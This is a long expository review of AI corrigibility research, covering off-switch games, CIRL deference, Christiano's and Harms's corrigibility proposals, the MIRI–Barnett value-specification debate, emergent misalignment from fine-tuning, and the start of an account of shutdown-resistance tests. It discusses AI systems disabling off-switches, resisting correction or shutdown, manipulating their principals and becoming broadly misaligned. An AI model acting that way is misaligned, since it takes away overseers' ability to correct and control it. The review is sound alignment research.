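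Making human behaviour uninformative to keep the AI uncertain would undermine the argument for deference. That argument requires people to be good at pursuing the true goal, in which case their behaviour carries information about it. Some uncertainty may remain anyway. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action would be best under two different goals, a robot that sees a person take it cannot become certain which goal the person has. But Yudkowsky's argument also covers this case. An AI that can't resolve its remaining uncertainty will act on the average of the possibilities, as if it had a fixed utility function, and will resist changes to the rule by which it learned.

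Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's values only from whether the person presses the switch. They point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, after well-calibrated uncertainty and human decisions that are reasonably good evidence of what people want.

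### Broader priors

Russell replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He objected that the paperclip AI is certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers gave it a prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before seeing any evidence, that ruled out everything else. He would start from a weak prior that excludes nothing and let the AI converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously along the way.

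A broader prior does help with the drug example. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to opiates being worth −10 and divides the rest equally between 6 and 10. Acting is now worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, and deferring to someone who never errs is worth 7.2. The agent will defer if it expects people to be wrong less than about 12% of the time.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found a similar effect in simulations. A person who is not perfectly rational gives a robot orders, and the robot infers the person's preferences from them. In theory, a robot with a correct model does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. But if its model leaves out features the person cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If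 the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient than it needs to be but still learns the right preferences eventually. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than an ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were.

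Carey replies that a faulty model can pass this test. Suppose the robot doesn't distinguish between a better action and a worse one, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either. It sees the person choose "the action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and does the wrong thing forever. If the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down. Carey also doubts that anyone can build a machine that is uncertain about everything that might matter, since reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use shortcuts, which could contain the same kinds of error.

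Broad uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a machine that could find plans nobody else had thought of would have very many.

Yudkowsky replied to Russell that an AI will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks that by then the average of its remaining possibilities will be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone knows how to state.

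Russell's other reply was that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final goal gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help. That is true if the error has small effects, but if value is fragile, an error that looks small may have large ones. A broad prior makes a large error less likely, but it does not guarantee that the remaining error will have small effects.

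### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the AI shares the person's interests.

In their example, an AI has some code to delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

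| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy for both of them, the AI acts without asking half the time.

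Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows. When the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues still assume that asking the person carries no penalty and that the AI and the person interact only once.

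Bypassing the person does no harm in this example because the AI's values are correct by assumption. However, the people most worried about shutdown have in mind machines that know far more than their operators, and the argument from uncertainty gives those machines the weakest reason to defer.

### What the prior has to get right

The Berkeley approach makes progress on specifying values. Russell compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. A machine that follows such a rule will also accept many corrections that a machine with a fixed goal would resist.

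But the approach doesn't remove the need for a safeguard, because the machine accepts correction only for errors that its prior treats as possible. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward function. Neth argues that when people can give misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and he presumes that the right prior is as hard to specify as the right reward function. Designers must also specify how behaviour reveals what people want. *The Veto Variable* notes that behaviour alone cannot settle both what people value and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke or may be failing to stop, and a machine needs a further assumption to tell which.

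Any safeguard depends on some part of the machine working, so the two approaches differ mainly in how much has to be right. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought such a system could probably be described in the CIRL framework, although his own attempts with utility indifference failed.

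Nayebi later combined the two approaches. He proves his results in an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game, but his agent defers because it ranks obedience above the task. It would still defer if it were certain what people wanted.

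## The case for making corrigibility the main target

MIRI and the Berkeley group both wanted a machine that ends up pursuing the right values, but they disagreed about what should keep people safe until it does. Other researchers propose first building a machine that aims to stay correctable, even if it has only a rough idea of what people value. People would then supply the values, either by improving the machine step by step or by telling it what to do.

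### Errors that shrink

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano presented an early version of this idea in *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post that uses the word more broadly than MIRI's paper of the same title. Christiano wants AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control, and respecting an off switch is a small part of that help.

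He has in mind an "act-based" agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. A simple version predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action. People who press an off button want the machine to turn off, and they don't want it to lie to them, so an agent that predicts their reactions well will turn off and tell the truth. It doesn't need the compensating terms of utility indifference, and it doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about people's deeper values, as the robot in the off-switch game does.

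This also gives Christiano an answer to Omohundro, who argued that agents protect their goals and treated agents with preferences about their own goals as an unusual exception. Overseers have preferences about whether a machine guards its goals against them, so this exception is normal for an act-based agent, and Christiano expects it to be typical of powerful AI.

Christiano then argues that such an agent's errors tend to shrink. An ordinary agent with a distorted version of people's preferences will build successors that share the distortion. A corrigible agent may have the same distortion, but it knows that its overseer would prefer a better approximation, so it helps to improve the one it has. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to roughly the same place. He compares AI systems that design their own successors to someone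 walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small misstep does little harm.

The earlier calculation of repeated attempts gives an idea of how much this could help. With a 10% chance of success per attempt and a constant 10% chance that each correction fails, 20 attempts gave a 0.52 chance of eventual success. If each successful correction instead halves the risk of the next one, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of success rises to 0.75, and the chance of an uncorrected failure falls from 0.47 to 0.15. More than half of that 0.15 comes from the first correction. Christiano's argument has the same weak point, since it helps only once someone has built a machine that is corrigible enough.

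Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would throw it out of the basin, and hopes that a good design makes those changes unlikely. He also says his argument applies mostly to situations like those in training. If the agent mispredicts its overseer in an unfamiliar situation, its corrigibility fails too, so he doesn't regard learned corrigibility as adequate protection against that kind of failure. He suggests adversarial training, in which developers search for cases where the system misbehaves and train on them. Christiano doesn't offer the safeguard that Soares and colleagues wanted, which would still work when other parts of the design had gone wrong.

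He is more critical of machines that accept correction only as a means to long-term goals they share with people. If a machine's version of those goals differs even slightly from what people actually want, the machine and the people become adversaries and the machine is no longer corrigible. He thinks this can happen in the Berkeley framework, because a machine's model of how people reveal their values will inevitably be wrong somewhere.

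### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, shares much of Christiano's picture but doubts that corrigibility will emerge from training a machine to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *0. CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (Harms, 2024), the overview of a series of essays, he proposes training directly for corrigibility and nothing else. A CAST agent treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its "principal", the person or group in charge, the power to fix its flaws. Harms expects this one aim to produce obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down.

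He gives two reasons for choosing corrigibility. First, he considers it a fairly simple concept, so imperfect training has a better chance of getting close to it than to the whole of human values. Second, a small error in training should be repairable. Diamond is simpler to define than corrigibility, but a machine that wants something close to diamond will defend that goal. An almost corrigible machine has much less reason to defend itself, and may help its makers finish making it corrigible.

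The second reason explains why Harms wants corrigibility to be the machine's only goal. Suppose a machine values both corrigibility and ethics, and its training got the ethics slightly wrong. Its makers ask to correct the ethics. If the machine values cooperation at 9 points but counts the change as a loss of 10 by its present ethics, it resists. Nayebi's ranked utility functions avoid this in theory, but Harms is considering machines that get their priorities from training, where nobody sets the weights exactly.

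According to Harms's interview with Robert Wiblin, earlier researchers wanted agents that pursued a useful goal, such as curing cancer, while also being corrigible. An agent with corrigibility as its singular target (CAST) would instead treat curing cancer as an instruction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) explains why such an agent would carry out instructions at all. Commands are one of the ways the principal corrects the agent, so ignoring even one would take power away from the principal. This applies even to a command to draw cats, which the agent might otherwise dismiss as having nothing to do with anyone's ability to correct it.

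Potham and Harms add short stories for teaching corrigibility to a language model. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They mark this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. In another, the agent finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and reports having done so. They mark this as a success, since the principal can always reopen the door but can't recover spoiled food.

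The paper is a research plan and reports no results. It lists several training methods, proposes trying them on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and suggests testing whether a model will drop its instructions for dealing with users when the principal contradicts them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) challenges the premise that corrigibility has to be the only goal, and claims to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal without loss of performance.

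### Harms's second thoughts

Harms also tried to turn his idea into a formula, which he later described as having "failed catastrophically". The formula measures how much power a person has, and the machine's task is to make that number large. It compares two imaginary cases:

1. The person has some real wish, but makes a request that expresses a different, randomly chosen wish (which may happen to be the same). The outcome is scored by the wish in the request.
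2. The person requests what they really want. The outcome is scored by a randomly chosen wish that had no influence on the request.

Power is the average score in the first case minus the average score in the second, so that it is zero when requests make no difference.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink scores 1, the wrong drink scores 0, and a disaster scores −100 whichever drink the person wanted. An obedient machine serves the drink the person requests. A second machine can tell which drink the person really wants. It causes a disaster whenever the person requests that drink, and otherwise serves the requested drink.

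| Machine | First case | Second case | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disaster if request and wish match | −49.5 | −100 | 50.5 |

The destructive machine scores a hundred times higher because the formula subtracts the value of a second case, which is very bad. Since real people mostly ask for what they want, the machine would cause the disaster almost every time. Deleting the subtraction removes this incentive, but then a machine facing an unclear request has a reason to gather power that would serve most possible wishes until the person clarifies. Harms discarded the formula and remarked that few people had checked his mathematics.

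His critique, published in November 2025, also covers the basin. Two machines may both behave almost corrigibly yet have very different designs. If, for example, many neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but none could reach it, the last step would require building an almost entirely new kind of mind, which small adjustments could not produce.

Harms also became more pessimistic about testing. An engineer can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, but then has to run it to learn whether the fault is gone too. Running a superintelligent machine to find out could be irreversible. Harms now expects that developers without a good theory of how such minds work will remove the visible signs of trouble long before they fix the underlying problem. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, but his doubts weaken the claim that made the proposal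 attractive, that people could reach corrigibility by gradual repair.

### What changed at MIRI

Harms says his agenda is independent work that other MIRI researchers may not endorse, so it would be wrong to read it as MIRI's conclusion. The texts from the years in between show a more limited change.

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues mention corrigibility as a subproblem of the last of their eight research topics, "averting instrumental incentives", which also covers deception and competition for resources. They rank neither value specification nor error tolerance first, but several of their topics concern getting a job done without drastic effects. "Impact measures" would limit a system's side effects, and "mild optimization" would have it stop once it had achieved the goal well enough. Their example is a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease that doesn't cover the planet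 in laboratories. Succeeding at this would not require a full theory of human values.

Yudkowsky called this more modest kind of machine a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The entry contrasts it with a "sovereign", Bostrom's word for a machine that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority. The task-directed machine might be easier to make safe because it can ask its users questions before and during a task. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky adds that it may need only limited abilities, but warns that limits are harder to design than they look, since gaining more power helps with almost any task.

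Arbital connects this to the "hard problem of corrigibility". The hope is that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building a machine to serve aliens. An agent with this core would reason as if it were incomplete and defer to an outside force. Arbital's page on limited AGI presents limitation as a possible part of the hard problem, because any agent building an imperfectly aligned helper would want to limit the helper.

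Yudkowsky was interested in the core but didn't want to rely on it alone. If people couldn't write it down and check it, a machine might seem corrigible while it was weaker than they were, then draw alarming conclusions from the same principle once it became more intelligent. He also wanted specific safeguards, including a suspend button, with the core as a second line of defence. Harms would put the core first and the specific safeguards second. He imagines a captain who tells a spaceship's AI to shut down while it is repairing the life-support system. An AI trained to stop instantly might leave the crew to die, whereas one that understood the purpose of correction would mention the life support and offer to reassemble it first. He doesn't object to a physical switch that cuts the power, as long as stopping instantly isn't a separate goal for the AI.

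Soares restated the institute's priorities in a talk at Google some time after the 2016 agenda. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he still puts value learning first. He thinks most of the critical work is designing a good process for learning values and connecting it properly to the part of the system that chooses actions, and he considers it most important to be able to check which goals the system has ended up with. He treats the suspend button as a "subproblem". He differs from 2015 on the first goals to give a machine, recommending limited tasks and advising against trying to solve all of morality at the outset.

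A machine given a limited task can still put unlimited effort into it. Soares's example is an enchanted broom whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it raises its expected utility by fetching more water in case there is a leak. So giving the machine a modest goal isn't enough, because it also has to limit the effort it puts into achieving that goal.

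Two other points in the talk bear on Christiano's argument. Soares says that a machine has a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, because they make it worse at achieving its goal, but a machine with a mistaken goal does no worse by the standard of that goal. Christiano's design tries to turn mistaken goals into false beliefs. The machine has to predict what the overseer wants, and it does worse at its own goal when it predicts wrongly. This works only if the machine really has the goal of satisfying the overseer. Soares also compares advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can correct after launch only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections already work.

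By 2022 Yudkowsky was treating the two aims as alternatives. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for expecting disaster, distinguishes building a sovereign with ideal values from building a corrigible machine without them, and he doubts either will work. Astral Codex Ten describes them as a sequence, in which people correct one corrigible machine after another and perhaps, after 10,000 tries, get a sovereign they can trust.

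The main change between 2014 and 2022 was that MIRI's researchers asked less of the first advanced machine. They moved from wanting it to learn humanity's values towards wanting it to complete a limited task safely. This made corrigibility more important, because a machine with such narrow instructions depends on people for everything else. But unlike Harms, none of these texts makes corrigibility a machine's sole purpose.

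### Is corrigibility simpler than human values?

The case for making corrigibility the main target depends heavily on corrigibility being simple. Manipulation is the most serious difficulty for this case, and Harms himself calls it the hard part of corrigibility.

A machine whose goal is to give its principal whatever the principal wants could do so most easily by changing what the principal wants. In a discussion of his proposal, Harms, writing as Raelifin, gives the example of a machine that makes people want paperclips. Its designers can add the condition that it must help in a natural way, without manipulation. He thinks that working out the details of this condition will lead either to corrigibility or to something considerably more complicated.

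But corrigibility needs the condition too. For example, when a principal has to approve the design of a chemical plant, the machine can present the accident statistics before or after the savings. Everything it reports is true in either case, but the order may determine whether the principal approves the design. The machine can't avoid influencing the principal, so it needs to distinguish influence that leaves the principal's judgement intact from influence that takes it over. People disagree about where that line is in advertising, politics and medicine, and their disagreements are partly about values.

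Training examples may not settle the matter either. Suppose a series of pictures could rewrite what a person wants. A machine might learn a concept of "the principal" that counts someone who has seen the pictures as damaged, or one that counts that person as having changed their mind. Machines with these two concepts would behave identically until one became clever enough to find the pictures. This is the same problem as the tanks and the weather, but the mistake is unusually hard to repair because it corrupts the people who would have to notice it.

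Christiano replies that recognizing whether someone is being misled is easier than devising a plan to mislead them. A machine capable of an elaborate deception should therefore be able to predict that its overseer would object, and its predictions should improve as it becomes more intelligent. This is a good answer for outright deception, but it is weaker for the chemical plant, where the overseer might not object to either presentation, even on reflection.

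Harms hoped that empowering people was the natural opposite of manipulating them, so that no separate definition would be needed. His formula was an attempt to make this idea precise, and its failure leaves open whether the idea is right. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

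Corrigibility probably requires specifying less than the whole of human values. A machine needs some account of what it means for people to judge freely, but it doesn't need to know what they will decide about art, justice or the distant future. This makes the problem smaller if those judgements can wait, though nobody has shown by how much. Someone must still specify what it means to judge freely, which the 2015 papers already describe as difficult. Soares saw no safe way to restrict a machine to valid moral arguments, for much the same reason.

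### Does it work against intelligence?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that corrigibility is "anti-natural". A machine that learns to solve hard problems learns the general lesson that it can achieve more if nothing stops it. A corrigible machine must make an exception for its makers. In *AGI Ruin* he compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the subject, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn to give that answer in familiar exercises, but the exception is likely to fail on new problems.

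Harms takes this seriously. He notes that even a corrigible machine should shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy its circuits, and that this habit of self-protection could easily spread to protecting itself from a programmer. Almost-corrigible machines might therefore drift away from corrigibility as they become more competent, whereas his proposal depends on them moving towards it. He doesn't know which tendency would be stronger.

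The arithmetic comparison is limited because the answer 555 is wrong whatever anyone wants, whereas shutting down is a mistake only for an agent with a goal that shutdown frustrates. An agent that aims to stay correctable makes no error by shutting down when told to. Yudkowsky's point still stands as a prediction that most of the training that makes a system capable will also teach it to avoid interference, and that a little training in deference won't undo this.

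Christiano disputes the view of learning behind the prediction. Yudkowsky worries that a machine would re-examine corrigibility once it became more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the machine reasons from the start, because people would supervise the individual steps of its reasoning during training. He thinks corrigibility would then be much less likely to reappear as an odd rule that the machine could argue itself out of. Neither had a system that could settle the question when they wrote.

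### Who gives the orders

If corrigibility works as intended, it creates another danger. Soares had already warned that letting a few people control early superintelligent systems would be a serious moral hazard, and he wanted the machine to act in everyone's interests. But a corrigible machine acts on its principal's instructions. Harms says that if the principal asks for a biological weapon, the machine should check repeatedly that the principal understands the consequences and isn't making a mistake, and then build it. In one of the stories that Potham and Harms wrote for training, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they label the refusal a failure of corrigibility.

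Their first reply is to distinguish the principal from ordinary users. The principal can instruct the machine to be helpful, harmless and honest with the public, and it will then refuse a user who asks for a weapon. This protects the public from other users but not from the principal. They rely on institutions to constrain the principal, through certification, audits, and legal liability for what a machine does under the principal's guidance. Harms imagines a group of perhaps five people, chosen by governments for their wisdom and stability, whose consensus would count as the principal's wish. He says that if no such people exist, the strategy is doomed and developers should abandon it.

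Potham and Harms also ask for technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. This fits poorly with their main idea. If the machine is built to care about the limits, keeping to them becomes a second goal, and by Harms's argument the machine may defend that goal against correction. The same argument counts against developers' documents that call for both safety and an AI's own ethics, even when they rank safety first. The limits could instead be a barrier outside the machine, but then the principal might ask the machine, which is obedient and very capable, to find a way around it.

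Soares replies differently in his talk. He would put off the question of who controls the machine until there is reason to think that anyone could get good results from it, since at present people with good intentions would cause the same catastrophes as people with bad ones. This order is sensible for a research programme but less reassuring as a policy, because whoever held the machine when the technical problem was solved would be able to use the solution.

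Aiming for the right values doesn't remove the hazard either, since whoever builds the sovereign could give it selfish goals. Yudkowsky argues that a sovereign's makers are tempted mainly during development, before they have any special power, while a task machine's users are tempted for as long as they use it. On this point, the older aim of building in the right values has a clear advantage, if people can achieve it.

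Good intentions may also not be enough if the principal can't keep up with the agent. Harms imagines being corrigible to a small child. He could explain his plans slowly and avoid anything irreversible, but things would go wrong if the child demanded many important decisions in a hurry. He hopes a machine could slow to its principal's pace, but he sees about a 25% chance that the work people need from it would be too fast or too complex for a team of wise operators to verify.

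### What the reversal changes

Much of this only postpones value specification. Christiano expects a corrigible machine to become aligned in the end. Harms suggests that a principal might ask such a machine to write a guide to building one that shares human values, and then follow it. Yudkowsky's task machine would likewise allow more time to specify values. The 2014 agenda already called for a machine that cooperates while its programmers improve a flawed first design. On timing, the MIRI papers had implied that corrigibility would come first and value specification later, and the later authors mainly make this order explicit and take it much further.

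Potham and Harms disagree with MIRI's 2014–2015 papers about what the machine is for. The agent in the 2015 shutdown model was useful only because of U_N, the programmers' attempt to write down their own goals as a utility function, and a CAST agent has no U_N. Soares and Fallenstein expected the benefit to come from a system having appropriate goals, whereas Potham and Harms expect it to come from the instructions people give the system. They hope that success with CAST would draw researchers away from value specification, which they call intractable.

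Soares argued against relying on instructions because a powerful machine's plans have side effects nobody thinks to rule out. Potham and Harms would have their machine, when asked for coffee, check that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind the coffee being gone. To do this, it would need to know a great deal about what people care about, but it would use that knowledge to warn its principal and avoid irreversible harm, rather than pursue those values as its own goals.

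## What trained models show about both assumptions

The coffee-making machine that Potham and Harms describe would need a lot of everyday knowledge about what matters to people. No machine had that knowledge when MIRI published its papers in 2014 and 2015. Large language models now have much of it, because they learn to predict an enormous body of human writing before developers train them to follow instructions. Their behaviour gives some evidence about the papers' assumptions that values are hard to specify and that a machine will resist correction unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

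### GPT-4 as a specification of values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should expect alignment to be easier than they once did. His evidence was that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant even when their literal words meant something else.

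Barnett thinks MIRI expected it to be hard to get a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is, and that GPT-4 was on the way to providing one about as good as an average person's judgement. Such a function could in principle become another machine's goal. His argument depends on the difference between this function and a machine that understands human values, which might lie about what it understands or stay silent, so that its makers couldn't use that understanding. He does not claim that MIRI expected machines to be unable to understand people.

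He points to older texts in which a machine does exactly what someone asked for and the result is terrible. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out instead of carrying her to safety.

Barnett also cites Soares's example, from a talk at Google, of an enchanted broom that floods a workshop. According to MIRI's transcript, the flood results from both the broom's unlimited effort and the scoring rule Mickey Mouse gave it, which leaves out most of what he cares about. Soares lists some of the missing terms, such as losing 10 points if the workshop floods and a million if somebody dies, and says there are many more. A language model can keep extending that list. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically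 at tasks like the broom's.

He suspects that MIRI's researchers were wrong about when machines would learn to use language well. If machines didn't learn this until just before they reached general intelligence, the skill would come too late to help with specifying goals. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

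### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He argues that a machine could predict human values perfectly without preferring them, and that their complexity is a problem because complicated things are harder to get into a machine's preferences than simple ones. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The finished machine might well contain ball bearings, but a lack of smooth ones is not what stops people from building it. He has since added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about what an AI would have to value, not what it could predict.

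One answer on Barnett's side is that if a language model already contains a good account of human values, a designer might not have to move the whole account into another machine's goal, since a short instruction to consult the language model could be enough. Bensinger objected that a machine could always have consulted a person, and asked what problem consulting an AI instead would solve. Other participants replied that a person is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the machine could judge every step of its planning.

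A harder objection is that a short description of the right goal helps only if the wrong goals need longer ones. A machine that models people well can represent "what people will rate highly" just as compactly as "what people value", and training on people's ratings rewards both. Soares recalls Yudkowsky explaining that a machine could find out which of the two its makers were rewarding by showing them something that only looked good and seeing whether they rated it highly.

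Soares thinks Barnett has picked out the easy part of specifying values, such as knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He says the hard part is finding concepts that would still be good if a very powerful machine optimized for them, and he doubts that ordinary people can do this directly. He also thinks that choosing something worth optimizing is less than a fifth of the whole alignment problem, and that most of the rest is getting a machine to aim at anything in particular.

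When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it arrives at something like coherent extrapolated volition. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, so a pass would not settle the dispute.

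### What the papers' wording supports

The MIRI researchers read their own papers correctly on whether machines would understand people. Soares wrote in 2015 that even a system smart enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly", and the same point appears in the 2014 agenda. Soares and Bensinger support their reading with a similar sentence from the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, but that sentence comes from the later version. The original abstract, which MIRI printed in its announcement, contains the warning that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

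That earlier wording suits Barnett better because it places the difficulty in the specification. The definition in Taylor et al. suits him better too, since they use "value specification" for research that makes it easier to express intended goals as objective functions. Bensinger recalls that the term was chosen reluctantly in 2014 for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once people could reliably build a machine that maximized diamonds. He calls this part smallish but nontrivial, and concedes that MIRI's use of the phrase was needlessly confusing.

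Some of the difficulties in the 2015 paper look smaller now. Soares worried that a learner might ask about wind and elevation for weeks before asking whether brains mattered. A current language model would get that right immediately. He also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "is no easy task", a line that Barnett quotes from the revised version. In context, that task involves more than producing good answers, because the extraction method has to keep working while the machine's model of its operator changes from a simple reward function to a body made of cells, atoms and quantum fields. GPT-4's answers about ethics don't show that anyone can do this.

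The papers also set a higher standard than agreement with people in ordinary cases, because the goal had to be one that a powerful search could safely maximize. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and a language model judges all but 100 of them as people would. Those 100 are harmful, but the model rates them above every good plan. Picking a plan at random carries a 0.01% chance of choosing one of those 100, but a machine that picks the highest-rated plan will choose one every time. This is what Soares meant by unforeseen maximums. A model with this flaw could still do very well on any list of moral dilemmas that people would think to write.

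Barnett considers such a standard unreasonable. Ordinary people already make the judgements that Yudkowsky's essay describes, and *AGI Ruin* requires only a machine that almost certainly won't kill everyone. This is a fair point about avoiding disaster, but it has less force against the 2015 paper, in which value learning was meant to do more than prevent disasters.

Both sides apply a distinction that the papers draw only in places. Barnett is right that MIRI considered it hard to get the content of human values into usable form, and language models have made much of this easier. MIRI's researchers are also right that their papers called for that content to be in the machine's goal, in a form that would survive strong optimization, and no conversation with GPT-4 could show that this had been achieved.

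A reader who later reviewed Barnett's post argued that people turned to alternatives such as corrigibility because they could not write human values into a utility function. The 2014 and 2015 papers don't quite fit this history, since they pursue value learning and corrigibility together. But if language models make a good first goal more likely, people following the papers' plan would need corrigibility as a safeguard less often, provided that the machine actually pursues the goal it can describe.

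### Fine-tuning that spreads

Barnett later restated his argument in terms of model behavior, writing that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, whereas people around 2015 had expected rigid pursuit of a flawed goal. His claim concerns pursuit as well as knowledge, and experiments with fine-tuning bear on it directly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialized set of examples.

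Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment. The result is surprising because nothing in the examples tells the model to behave badly elsewhere.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, then tried to repair it by "steering", which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. They had extracted the vector from the original, well-behaved model, where it pointed towards honesty. They used it in two versions of steering and measured honesty with a separate test called MASK.

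| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment score | Honesty on MASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| After fine-tuning on risky financial data | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then steered (first version) | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned, then steered (second version) | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

A vector from the old model still worked in the new one, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning had not moved the direction that represents honesty. This fits the distinction between knowing and pursuing quite well, since the model seems to have kept its representation of honesty while giving honest answers less often. The evidence is indirect, because a direction in a network's activations is not the same as knowledge of what people value. A more direct experiment would ask the fine-tuned model to judge other people's conduct and compare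 those judgements with its own behaviour.

The model's good behaviour was also easy to change. It gave no misaligned answers at first, but one round of training on financial examples raised the rate to about two in five. A developer who had tested only the original model would have learned very little about the retrained one, even though the two share nearly all their knowledge of the world. Steering removed up to half of the misaligned answers without further training.

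Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes. The damage was broad, but it affected some evaluation questions much more than others. The researchers varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning to look for a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and they found no strong example. However, they could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning, so developers may get some warning.

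These results resemble the problem Soares illustrated with tanks and sunshine, but his program had learned too little about tanks. The model here already has a great deal of knowledge, and the examples seem to change which parts of that knowledge affect its behavior.

Some participants in the Barnett debate would reject this description because they doubt that language models pursue anything. One argued that what these systems do is either entirely different from human wanting or a poor imitation of it. Another replied that nobody has the evidence to say that a model only predicts and has no preferences, and that success in changing a model's behaviour is evidence of control over its motives. If the second participant is right, the fine-tuning experiments show that this control is easy to gain and easy to lose by accident.

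### Shutdown tests

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), by the nonprofit Palisade Research, reported tests of whether language models let people switch them off. Schlatter et al. (2026) reported a larger version in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad's review of the work, they gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request for a problem would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

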